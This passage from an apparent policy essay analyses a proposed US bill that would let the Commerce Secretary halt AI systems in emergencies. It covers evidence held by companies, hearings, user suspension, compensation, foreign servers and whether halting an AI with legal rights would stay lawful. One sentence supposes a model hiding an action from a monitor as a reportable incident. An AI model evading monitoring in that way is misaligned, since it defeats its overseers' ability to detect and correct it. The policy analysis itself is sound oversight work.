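- how many different harmful tasks it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Lieu's bill mostly lacks a trigger for misuse, and a statute could use such a scale as one. The first criterion needs care, because if companies could always point to a competitor's equally capable model, none of them would ever have to withdraw one, and the standard would weaken with each release. An official could address this by applying the same measure to all the models at once. The scale would also restrain the companies drafting it, so somebody else should set the level at which a halt follows.

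### Evidence in the company's hands

The company holds most of the facts that would justify an order. If a model hides an action from a monitor, only the people who run the monitor are likely to notice. Lieu's bill gives the company 15 days to report this, far longer than most of the emergencies the power is meant for would last. A prompt report also gives the Secretary grounds for a shutdown, so the company has a reason to decide that what it saw wasn't an incident.

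The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony, but would first have to suspect something. The duty to preserve weights and records begins only when an order arrives, and by then the company may have deleted the logs needed to judge whether the order was right. Starting that duty at the first serious alert would cost little and help both sides. It would help an innocent company most, since the company could use the records to prove that nothing had happened.

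Outsiders can fill some of the gap, as Amazon's researchers did in June. But informants can have conflicting interests. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and also develops AI models. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If an independent body had published such findings within a few days of the order, the argument about whether there was an emergency might have ended much sooner.

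### The rights of companies, users and AI systems

American courts normally expect the government to hold a hearing before it takes away something valuable. In a real emergency they let officials act first, as long as a prompt hearing follows. Lieu's bill relies on this exception. Its weak point is that the Secretary doesn't have to give the company any evidence with the order, so the company may have nothing specific to answer, as Anthropic complained in June. When the evidence is secret, the government could show it to a judge or to lawyers with security clearance.

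Beyond the general risk that officials will misuse a shutdown power, Lieu's bill raises a specific free-speech problem. Companies would have to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or a company's terms of service, and the Secretary could order them to do so after a covered incident. Terms of service forbid many legal activities, so an official could use one emergency to cut off people who had no part in it. The duty of proportionality might prevent this, but deleting the reference to terms of service would be a more reliable protection. Such abuse would also be harder to discover because nonpublic information that companies give the Secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Existing export rules make exceptions for published software, which the Harvard Law Review essay connects to First Amendment values, but the bill has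 no equivalent.

Shutting down an AI system could still be lawful if AI systems one day had legal rights. Health officials can quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, despite their rights, and courts can freeze a company's assets or dissolve it, although it is a legal person. A temporary halt that preserves the model's weights is more like quarantine than execution, because the system can resume where it stopped. Rights might change the procedure. Somebody might have to speak for the system at the review, officials might need a stronger reason to keep it off for years, and deleting it could require a separate decision. But even if the system had a right to a hearing, officials could switch it off first and hold the hearing afterward, which is how Lieu's bill already treats the company.

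### Who pays for a mistake

Lieu's bill provides no compensation for a company whose system the Secretary halts in error, or for its customers. Either would find it hard to sue the federal government, which generally can't be made to pay damages for officials' discretionary decisions. The bill also doesn't protect a company if its customers sue for breach of contract because it obeyed an order. A company could add a clause about government orders to its contracts, and large ones probably have, but a clear rule would let it shut the system down without consulting its lawyers first.

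Because an agency loses no revenue when it orders a halt, it may halt systems too readily. If the government had to compensate companies for mistaken halts that lasted more than, say, three days, it would have a reason to review its evidence quickly without hesitating to order the halt. But the payments could be so large that an agency with a small budget might avoid necessary orders as well as mistaken ones. Legislators could reduce that risk by paying compensation from general government funds and only where the agency had no reasonable basis for the order.

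A company may wait too long to halt its own system. If it stops a hospital's model on a false alarm, the hospital may sue, but if it leaves the model running, it can hope that no harm follows. Protecting companies from lawsuits over halts made in good faith would correct this. The protection should not cover a company that gave no notice or had no fallback plan, because that would encourage carelessness.

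### Servers and copies abroad

The June order took effect worldwide because Commerce addressed it to the company that controlled the service, wherever the servers were. Orders under Lieu's bill would also go to the company. Its definition of a covered company doesn't mention nationality, so it would include a foreign developer with enough revenue, but one with no staff or property in the United States could ignore the order and the penalties. Kennedy's bill applies to developers that sell in the United States, so a foreign developer could escape it by giving up its American customers. The British amendment would have depended on where the data centre was, so it could have reached a foreign company's model in Britain but not a British company's model in Ireland.

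None of these approaches would stop a copy that a stranger runs in a country whose government won't help. Two governments could also give conflicting orders if one demanded a halt and the other legally required its hospitals' suppliers to keep services running. An agreement on who decides would have to exist before the emergency, and none of the proposals provides for one.

The company-based approach also lets one country switch off a service in all the others. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that, whether or not the June order was justified, Europeans should not read it as a deliberate kill switch against them. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too, but the motive makes no difference to a European hospital that loses a service. Under Lieu's bill, the hospital would receive notice where practicable but have no right to challenge the order.
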